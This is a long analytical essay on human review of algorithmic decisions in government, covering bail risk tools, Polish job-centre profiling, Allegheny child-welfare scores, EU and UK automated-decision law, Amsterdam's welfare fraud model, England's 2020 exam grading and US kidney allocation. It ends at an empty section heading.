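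The best evidence on accuracy comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either releases a person on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw this recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

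The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases where the judge had not seen it and 24.5 per cent where the judge had. The judge therefore took some notice of it, but the decisions became no more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If seeing the recommendation had led the judge to release more of these people, the number given unnecessary cash bail would have fallen by the same amount. The researchers found no significant change.

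They also estimated that replacing the judge with the formula would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. Whether the judge was better depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary cash bail was only about a third as bad.

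An earlier paper by Kosuke Imai and colleagues on the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men, but no substantial change in racial differences.

All these studies concern simple formulas, and the Virginia and Kentucky reforms are well over a decade old. More recent research has not overturned the studies' findings. Dyevre (2026) reviews the literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

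### Polish counsellors who rarely disagreed

From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and chose from set answers, and the software used these and existing records to calculate a score from 24 questions. About a third of people were put in the third profile, for those with the poorest prospects, which excluded them from most training and job programmes. They had no right of appeal, so the counsellor's power to change the profile was an important safeguard.

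Counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to early ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Many knew they could, since 49.3 per cent had done so at least once. But to change a profile, they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

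The counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. *How context matters* (2025) points out that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits. But a Polish counsellor had good reasons to accept the computer's result even if she could see that it was wrong.

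The software was probably wrong too often for the low override rate to be reassuring. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44 per cent of local job centres called it useless in their daily work.

The rate also misses much of the discretion that counsellors used. When they asked what made it hard to find work, they had 22 answers to choose from, but homelessness was not among them. For a homeless person, one counsellor would choose "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought the real problem was. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise describes staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Unemployed people could not challenge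 these choices because they never saw which answers the counsellor had picked.

The counsellors' overrides and workarounds left the system in place. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. The documents included 23 laws and bills, official guidance, and material on particular risk assessment tools. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, and others require that officials keep their discretion. The strictest require oversight to be "meaningful", but none defines the word.

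Green argues that most research shows people cannot oversee algorithms as these policies require. They defer to wrong results and override correct ones. Explanations can increase their trust in a mistaken recommendation, and automation bias persists even after training. Requiring human review may therefore do harm by reassuring the public and making a bad system easier to adopt. Green thinks an agency that wants staff to overrule a tool regularly should improve the tool or stop using it.

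One of Green's examples is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the faults of COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that if a score may support only decisions that a judge would have reached without it, there is no reason to use it.

He also argues that these rules shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. In Poland, the ministry designed the questionnaire and the warning, and the counsellor's workload left her about five minutes per person. Yet if a homeless woman wrongly lost access to training, the record would show that a counsellor had accepted the result. This can be consistent with Albright's idea that a recommendation protects the official, because a judge who follows one may escape public criticism, while a junior employee has less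 power to pass the blame upwards.

Rather than leaving decisions to machines, Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system.

His argument is strong against policies that assume review will work. It is weaker as a claim about what officials can do, because much of the evidence measures whether they improve on a tool's predictions. Virginia's judges did badly by that standard partly because they cared about blame as well as risk. In Dane County, the tool did not improve the judge's decisions, but it would have done worse on its own than the judge did.

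### Screeners who caught wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to test human review on real cases. Staff on the county's child abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, the county's software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for the family. It labels cases "mandatory" when the risk of a child's removal from home is highest, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For a time, the fault fed wrong data into the calculation. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

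De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done in 11,802 cases, some from before the tool was introduced. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. After these investigations, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that staff had good reason to investigate them.

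The study looked back at events, so it cannot show which feature of the workplace caused the result. It also treats the recalculated score as correct, although a correctly calculated score can still predict poorly. And staff still investigated most of the families that had been given the mandatory label by mistake.

Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that officials merely approve what a computer tells them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Staff heard the call, and they had time to look up and read the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to assess families before the tool existed, and staff who start later may never learn to do so without it.

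### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public bodies, because it lets a government permit its own automated decisions by passing a law.

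Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add an official who signs everything. Under European guidelines, described in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), organisations may not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The consultation paper adds that meaningful intervention still has no full definition.

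The EU Court of Justice closed a loophole in the rule in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Without the ruling, the applicant might have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

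This test depends on what happens in practice, whoever formally decides. The case concerned a private lender, but if courts apply the same reasoning to public bodies, a Polish profile would probably count as the decision because counsellors changed so few of them, while a Virginia risk score probably would not because judges often departed from it.

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

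The Act allows more decisions to be made without a human than the old rule did. The main restrictions now apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, an organisation can rely on software alone if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Many people who would have had human review before a decision must therefore ask for it afterwards. Green objected to this arrangement in the GDPR because people may already have been harmed by the time they ask, and many do not know they can ask.

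The European and British tests both depend on how much influence a person has over the result, but influence is a poor guide to whether that person improves it. Kentucky's judges had plenty of influence, and their decisions produced a much larger racial gap than the recommendations alone would have. Some official guidance Green reviewed even suggests treating decisions as solely automated if staff agree with the computer too often. But staff should rarely disagree with an accurate system, and an agency could meet such a standard by encouraging random overrides.

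### When review catches errors

The contrast between Allegheny and Poland gives the best indication of what reviewers need.

| | Allegheny County | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the result | The call itself and the family's records | A short interview and existing records |
| Time | Enough to read the records | About five minutes a person |
| Authority to disagree | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest-risk cases | Yes, with a written justification |
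| Pressure to agree | Some, because of the approval rule | A warning on screen, possible checks by the ministry and fear of supervisors |
| What staff did | Declined to investigate 43% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake | Changed 0.58% of all profiles |

The two percentages are not directly comparable because nobody knows how many Polish profiles were wrong. The two workplaces also differed in too many ways to show which condition mattered most. Both required staff to justify disagreement to someone, so a modest requirement like this does not necessarily prevent review. It probably hinders review more when staff have too little time to prepare a justification.

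Reviewers seem to need information beyond the score. A reviewer who sees only the score can do little except trust or distrust it, whereas Allegheny's staff could compare it with the call and the records. Reviewers also need the authority to change the outcome, which assessors using the Australian aged care tool lacked. They met the person at home but could not change the funding level.

An agency can test its reviewers by including wrong results in some of their cases, as the fault in Allegheny did by accident, and counting how many they catch. It would have to use old cases or stop the wrong results from taking effect. It should include correct results too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. This test measures only whether reviewers notice mistakes. For discretionary decisions, the agency would also need to read officials' reasons, because a count of overrides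 may not distinguish leniency towards a teenager from leniency towards white defendants.

Reviewers can also judge individual cases well and still leave the cause of an error in place. Allegheny's staff rejected many wrong scores, apparently without discovering the fault that produced them, because each staff member saw one family at a time. Someone has to examine the overrides together, look for a common cause and have the power to suspend the software. Otherwise staff will keep correcting the same mistake in the cases where they notice it.

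## Can better predictions justify automated decisions?

The failings of human reviewers are also an argument for giving software a larger role. Two officials may treat the same person differently, and either may be harsher on women or foreigners without realising it. Someone jailed for a month because a judge guessed wrong has little reason to prefer that a person made the decision. A system that predicted more accurately could jail fewer people who would have come back to court, and investigate fewer people who had made no mistake. It would also treat two people with the same record alike.

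### New York's bail decisions

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied 554,689 defendants whom New York City judges had released or held before trial between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on some of these cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest, also called *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, notes that failure to appear was the only legal basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases. The model therefore predicted the same outcome that judges were supposed to predict.

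Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released missed court. Comparing the model with judges across all cases is harder because, as in the Dane County trial, nobody can observe what a defendant would have done after a different decision.

To get round this, the researchers relied on some judges releasing more people than others, and on defendants being assigned to judges more or less by chance. In an invented example, lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and strict judges release 800 of another 1,000 much like them. The model then picks the 100 riskiest of the 900 to jail. Court records show how the remaining 800 behaved, because the lenient judges released them all. If 85 of them missed court, compared with 110 of the 800 whom the strict judges released, the model was better than the strict judges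 at choosing whom to jail.

The model performed better in comparisons of this kind. Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team estimated that using it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Either change could also reduce racial disparities in who went to jail. These figures are often reported as reductions in crime because the study uses "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates.

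Both estimates involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed some of them for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made in court. Some evidence suggests that judges' impressions did not help on average. A second model, which only imitated the judges' usual decisions, did better than the judges, apparently because it ignored whatever made them depart from those usual decisions.

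The estimates also assume that the model decides alone, but officials can change a system's effects. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Some judges can still be good even when the average is poor. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, it is unclear whether most of the other judges do too.

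New York later introduced a much simpler tool that adds up points for eight factors. Its creators projected that it would recommend release without conditions for 86.7 per cent of Black defendants and 90.7 per cent of white defendants, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice.

### Twenty-one magistrates in Texas

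Inconsistency is easier to demonstrate than inaccuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, the magistrate either sets a bail amount or grants a personal bond, a promise to return that requires no upfront payment. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a short series of yes-or-no questions, on matters such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants, that would reproduce the decisions.

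For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such a formula matched at least 85 per cent of decisions. The magistrates were less predictable than this suggests, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18 per cent of cases that no good formula could explain. They read the records of 100 of these cases, and every one involved an error on a form, charges from outside the county, or a detail that was not in the data. Two family assault cases, for example, looked similar in the data, so a program using that data would have treated them alike, but only one defendant got a personal bond, because the other's attack was more severe.

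The formulas differed widely between magistrates, and those for two of them gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Each magistrate decided similar cases the same way about 76 per cent of the time, but magistrates agreed with one another only about 55 per cent of the time. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55 per cent as close to random guessing. That comparison is doubtful, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the cases, and two people who each refused at random that often would agree about 71 per cent of the time. The gap between 76 and 55 per cent is better evidence that a defendant's chance of going home depended on which magistrate was sitting.

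The study did not examine what defendants did after release, so it cannot show whose formula was best. The county could make its magistrates consistent by imposing any one of the 21 formulas, including the worst. The county could also debate and publish a rule without predicting anything.

### Seven objections to predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that prediction is usually the wrong basis for decisions about individuals. The paper defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is one of its examples. Robodebt would not count, because it applied a formula that people had written.

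They argue that the public has gone along with these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. If a system does not deliver these, the people who use it are exceeding the power entrusted to them. Based on seven objections, they expect that most systems will not deliver what was promised.

| Objection | Example | Would greater accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction does not show which action helps | A student whom a college expects to drop out may just be moving to another city | No |
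| The data measure the wrong thing | A health programme used the cost of care to stand for the need for care | No; the system would predict the wrong thing better |
| The people scored differ from those in the training data | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data | Yes, if the agency measures accuracy where it uses the system |
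| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two facts did about as well as COMPAS with 137 | Yes, as far as anyone can achieve it |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after criticism of Allegheny County's | Partly, because there would be fewer errors |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Staff must explain the model and review each complaint | Partly, because fewer people would have grounds to complain |
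| People adapt to the score | Under one proposal for allocating kidneys, patients whose kidneys failed younger would have been likelier to get a transplant | No, if people change their behaviour once they know the rule |

The first objection is the most important for the New York study. In 2015 Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some policy problems need only a forecast, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only if it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found a real policy problem like this. Jail stops people from missing court, but less drastic measures may also help. When Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) tested text message reminders on New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences, missed court dates fell by about a fifth. Even a perfect ranking of defendants by risk might not show that some of them needed only a reminder.

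To test whether the objections apply widely, Wang and colleagues chose eight consequential systems from 47 candidates and found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in each. Partial evidence sometimes meant a study of a similar system or their own analysis, and the eight were not a random sample. Their findings are therefore a better reason to ask every developer about these problems than to expect every system to fail. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", which would put the burden of proof on developers. In the abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make the milder claim that these systems fail on their own terms.

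Most of the objections also apply to judges, who must predict the future too. Wang and colleagues accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Their suggested alternatives include simple public rules and, for scarce opportunities such as research grants, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They concede that a lottery may not suit bail.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

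Amsterdam tried to deal with many of these problems in advance. Its Smart Check model was meant to replace the caseworkers who choose which new welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

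The city chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace to particular facts about an applicant. The model used 15 such facts, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Officials consulted privacy experts and the consultancy Deloitte, and assessed the model's effect on human rights. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human checks. One official would confirm that a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

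The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients. The council's objections led the developers to remove age and other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the whole project to stop. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias by the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of those with it. Among the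 people it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about the Dutch, a conflict between measures like the one that arose over COMPAS. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had been worth investigating, and more weight to those in which one had not. For Western applicants they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between facts typical of non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

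In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the joint investigation, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were worse off than foreigners.

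The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account rests on a good comparison, because Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no parallel result to compare it with. Privacy law also kept reporters from seeing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city ran the reporters' tests itself and returned only totals. Because there were so few applications, some of the reversal may have been due to chance.

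The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Developers could have raised the score at which the model flagged someone, but that would not necessarily have removed the new bias. It was also unclear what "accurate" meant, because the model learned from officials' past judgements about which cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these were subjective.

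In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €535,000. Applicants went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought this avoided the issue. He had a point, since nobody had asked the caseworkers to prove that they did not discriminate. It is reasonable to demand more of a new system before adopting it, but the city's test had also revealed a problem with the old one. The city has postponed its promised report on caseworkers' bias several times.

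### England's exam grades in 2020

Amsterdam's model fell short of the city's own standards. The method used by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, kept national results close to those of earlier years, which was one of its main aims, but the government still had to withdraw it within days.

The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so schools sent Ofqual a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. In A-levels, the exams on which universities base most offers, the generous predictions would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 per cent to about 38 per cent. For larger groups of pupils, Ofqual therefore ignored the predicted grades and kept the rankings. It estimated each school's grades from its results over the previous three years, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned them in rank order.

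Suppose 20 pupils at a school take chemistry, and the calculation gives the school two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The two pupils at the top of the ranking get As and the next six get Bs. Even if the top pupil is the best chemist the school has ever taught, she gets an A rather than an A*, because the school has no record of A* grades. Her own earlier exam results count only as a small part of the adjustment for the whole group.

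Past results are a poor guide for very small groups, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for groups of five or fewer and gave them some weight in groups of up to about 15. Small classes are more common in private schools, so these schools kept more of their teachers' generous grades. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, Ofqual's calculation had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. After protests, the government abandoned the calculation on 17 August. Pupils received their teacher's grade instead, unless the calculated one was higher.

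Ofqual had a good reason to adjust grades, because if teachers' predictions stood, a pupil with a cautious teacher could lose a university place to one with an optimistic teacher. But that does not justify the chemist's grade. A grade is supposed to certify what she has learned, and hers depended on people who had left the school before she took the course. If the method had given 95 per cent of pupils exactly the grade they would have earned, that would show that few people were in her position. It would not give her a reason for her grade based on her own work, and she could not prove the grade wrong because nobody had examined her. She could sit an exam that autumn, but that was too late for most university places that year.

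A defendant who wants bail is in a different position because the law requires the court to make a forecast, and any forecast about one person relies on what other people have done. She can object that the court ignored something important about her, but no test can establish whether she will return to court. An average is much harder to defend when an agency can get direct evidence about a person at a reasonable cost, as Robodebt's officials could have done by asking for pay records.

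### Predicting who needs help when help is scarce

Prediction seems least threatening when an agency uses it to offer help. Wisconsin's public schools have used an early warning system for more than a decade to estimate each pupil's risk of not graduating, so that staff can support those at high risk. Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues evaluated nearly ten years of its predictions in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. To test whether labelling pupils as high-risk helped them, they compared pupils who scored just above and just below the cutoff. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

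They also argued that the schools did not need individual scores, because a simple method using only information about pupils' schools and districts could direct help just as efficiently, even if the individual predictions were very accurate and the help worked. Pupils at the same school tend to face similar risks, so once staff know which schools have low graduation rates, a separate score for each child adds little. This depends on disadvantage being concentrated in particular schools. A welfare office whose applicants all live in one city may not be able to target help this way.

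The amount of help available can matter more than the quality of the prediction. Suppose a district has 50 places on a tutoring programme that keeps one in five would-be dropouts in school. If 40 per cent of the pupils it selects would otherwise have dropped out, the programme reaches 20 of them and keeps 4 in school. If better prediction raised that share to 60 per cent, it would keep 6. Doubling the places to 100 would keep 7, even if the extra pupils were less at risk and the share fell to 35 per cent overall. Whether adding places is the better choice depends on what they cost, which an agency will overlook if it considers only its model.

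Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that ranking people can widen the relative gap between groups as resources shrink. In an example of the kind they analyse, groups A and B have 100 people each. The high-priority category contains 60 people from A and 40 from B, and everyone else is low priority. The agency serves the high-priority category first, and everyone within a category has an equal chance of being served.

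| Places available | Group A served | Group B served | A's chance relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 70% | 1.14 times |
| 50 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 times |

The gap stays at 10 percentage points, but A's relative advantage grows. If the top category contained almost nobody from group B, the ratio could become very large. An agency can keep the ratio the same as the budget falls by reserving a fixed share of places for each category, as long as no category has more places than people.

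This simplified model does not show that the widening gap is unjust. If group A really has more people in urgent need, ranking is meant to serve them first. But greater accuracy would not stop the gap from widening, because this happens even when everyone is in the right category. Someone in group B may therefore have no chance of housing this year even though the system is working well.

### When results count

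Good results are a strong reason to prefer one lawful method over another when both address the legally relevant question. New York's judges and the model predicted the same thing. If the model proved better in live use, a defendant jailed on a judge's worse forecast could fairly ask why the court had not used the model. The court would still have to let her correct her record, and it would have to consider whether a court-date reminder would be enough instead of jail.

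To justify automating decisions, a system's predictions must be better in live use than those of the officials it would replace or assist. Amsterdam's model looked fairer and more accurate than caseworkers until it scored new applicants. A public body also needs to show that acting on the predictions helps. The accuracy of Wisconsin's scores did not establish this.

When a decision is supposed to depend on what a person has done, has earned or is legally entitled to, accuracy across a population cannot replace evidence about that person, though it can help an agency decide where to look for that evidence. Bad results are more decisive than good ones. If a fraud model finds no more errors than caseworkers do, a city has no reason to use it on applicants, however carefully its designers consulted the public and explained the scores.

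## Which automated decisions do people accept, and why?

England dropped its exam grading calculation four days after pupils saw their results. A computer has ranked Americans waiting for a kidney under broadly the same rules since 2014. A system's survival is only rough evidence that people see its decisions as legitimate, because it may also survive if people don't notice it or see no way to fight it.

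### How the kidney ranking works

Around 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and there are not enough kidneys for all of them. In 1984 Congress made donated organs a national resource that nobody may sell, and told the government to set up a matching system. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. When a deceased donor has not chosen a recipient for a kidney, a computer program ranks the suitable patients.

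The program uses two scores. One rates how long the kidney should last compared with others. The other, Estimated Post Transplant Survival (EPTS), rates how long adult patients are likely to live after a transplant. OPTN's *Learn about EPTS* lists its four inputs: age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. Patients in the best fifth on this score get the first offers of the best fifth of kidneys. The survival score doesn't count for any other kidneys. Points then set the order, according to HRSA's guide. Patients earn them for waiting time, a close tissue match, being a child, or having an immune system that would reject most donors' organs.

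Suppose a 30-year-old woman without diabetes has spent one year on dialysis, and a 60-year-old man with diabetes has spent six. They are alike in every other way that affects their ranking. The program ranks her above him for a kidney in the best fifth, but below him for any other.

### The argument over years of life

The network's board ordered a full review of the old rules in 2003, according to an OPTN timeline. Under those rules, a kidney from a young donor might go to an old patient with few years to live, while a young patient got one from an old donor and later needed another transplant. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes this waste as the reason for the overhaul.

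The first proposal was to maximise "life years from transplant". For each patient, the program would estimate survival with the kidney, subtract expected survival on dialysis, and favour those who would gain the most years. In February 2007 hundreds of people met in Dallas to discuss it, including surgeons, nurses, social workers and data scientists, as well as transplant recipients and living donors. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the process, describes the meeting in a panel discussion transcribed in Hendrix's *Voices in the Code* (2023), which has the same name as his book.

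The organisers showed charts of who would gain and lose under the proposal. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke at lunch. He had delayed his kidney failure by running marathons and following his doctors' advice for decades. The proposal would have given him a much better chance of getting a kidney if he had fallen ill younger.

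Grawe thought the number of years a patient would gain from a kidney was the wrong basis for choosing who gets one. He didn't dispute the forecast that a 25-year-old would gain more years from the same kidney, which was probably right, so a more accurate model would not have resolved his objection. Other patients and advocates made similar complaints, and the network dropped the plan.

The second proposal matched the healthiest fifth of kidneys with the patients likely to live longest, and the rest with patients close to the donor's age. This would have kept each age group's chances roughly as they were, but the government objected that it broke the law against age discrimination. The network kept the rule for the healthiest kidneys and dropped the age matching. It replaced the old algorithm on 4 December 2014, according to Data & Society.

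The new rules also allow a patient's waiting time to be backdated to the start of dialysis. Previously it began when a doctor added them to the list, which favoured people with good medical care, who were more often white. Transplant rates for listed patients of different races moved closer together after 2014, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

Robinson found that participants changed one another's minds about what would be fair, though he had expected public input only to collect opinions they already held. He also thinks the process worked only because somebody paid for plain-language summaries, graphs and annual audits. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which does not run the ranking, carries out the audits.

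Some of this acceptance has a simpler explanation, which is that somebody has to decide who gets a kidney. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that researchers propose ways to make an algorithm fair without asking whether anyone should have the power it exercises. For kidneys, the answer is obviously yes. A city could choose not to score welfare applicants for fraud, so it would have more to justify even if it held equally good meetings.

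### What the debate missed

For ten years people argued about how to rank patients, but hardly anyone mentioned where patients lived, even though the network offered organs within fixed local zones and waiting times could differ 20-fold between them. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued in 2017 because a lung from just across the state border would have gone to somebody less ill. The network later replaced the zones with circles around the donor's hospital. Robinson notes that a court settled in days an issue the participants had barely discussed. The participants also paid little attention to how people got onto the list. Hospitals may be reluctant to list patients who seem likely to struggle with care after the operation, and patients who aren't listed are never ranked.

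Two later corrections concerned race. Laboratories had used an equation that made Black patients' kidneys seem healthier than they were, so these patients qualified for the list later. The network required hospitals to restore the lost waiting time, and Black candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, according to the American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity by Removing Race* (2026). The second correction was to the score for donor kidneys, which had rated kidneys from Black donors as likely to fail sooner. The network removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the formula on 31 October 2024 (OPTN, 2025).

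The most serious complaint now is that staff do not follow the ranking. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, ConsultantLive, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys went to patients out of turn in 2024, or 22.6 per cent of all transplants from deceased donors. Organ agencies defend the practice as a way to save kidneys that would otherwise go to waste after many refusals. But staff now leave the list much earlier, at a median of 28th place rather than 393rd, according to the same article. HRSA told the network's patient committee in August 2025 that the data did not support the claim that skipping patients was necessary to avoid waste, according to OPTN's summary of the meeting.

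In most of the cases so far, people wanted an official to overrule the computer, but DPC, an organisation run by dialysis and transplant patients, objected that officials were overruling the computer's ranking of patients for kidneys, often because a transplant for someone else was easier to arrange (DPC, 2025). Patients had accepted a published order, and private exceptions looked to them like queue-jumping. In May 2025 DPC asked HRSA to find out whether skipping patients on the list saved kidneys. In August 2025 the federal health department, HHS, launched a public dashboard of departures from the list. In March 2026 a working group was still preparing its recommendations (OPTN, 2026).

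The dispute also stalled the next reform, "continuous distribution". In an exercise in early 2022, 431 people had weighed its priorities against one another, such as waiting time against efficient placement (OPTN, 2022). In July 2025 HRSA paused the work until the network dealt with the skipping. One member of the kidney committee called the pause disappointing because the two efforts could proceed together.

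Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that donations fell in 2025. The scrutiny that year was also about patient safety and misconduct at the agencies that recover organs, so the drop does not show that people rejected the ranking.

### Benefits without an application

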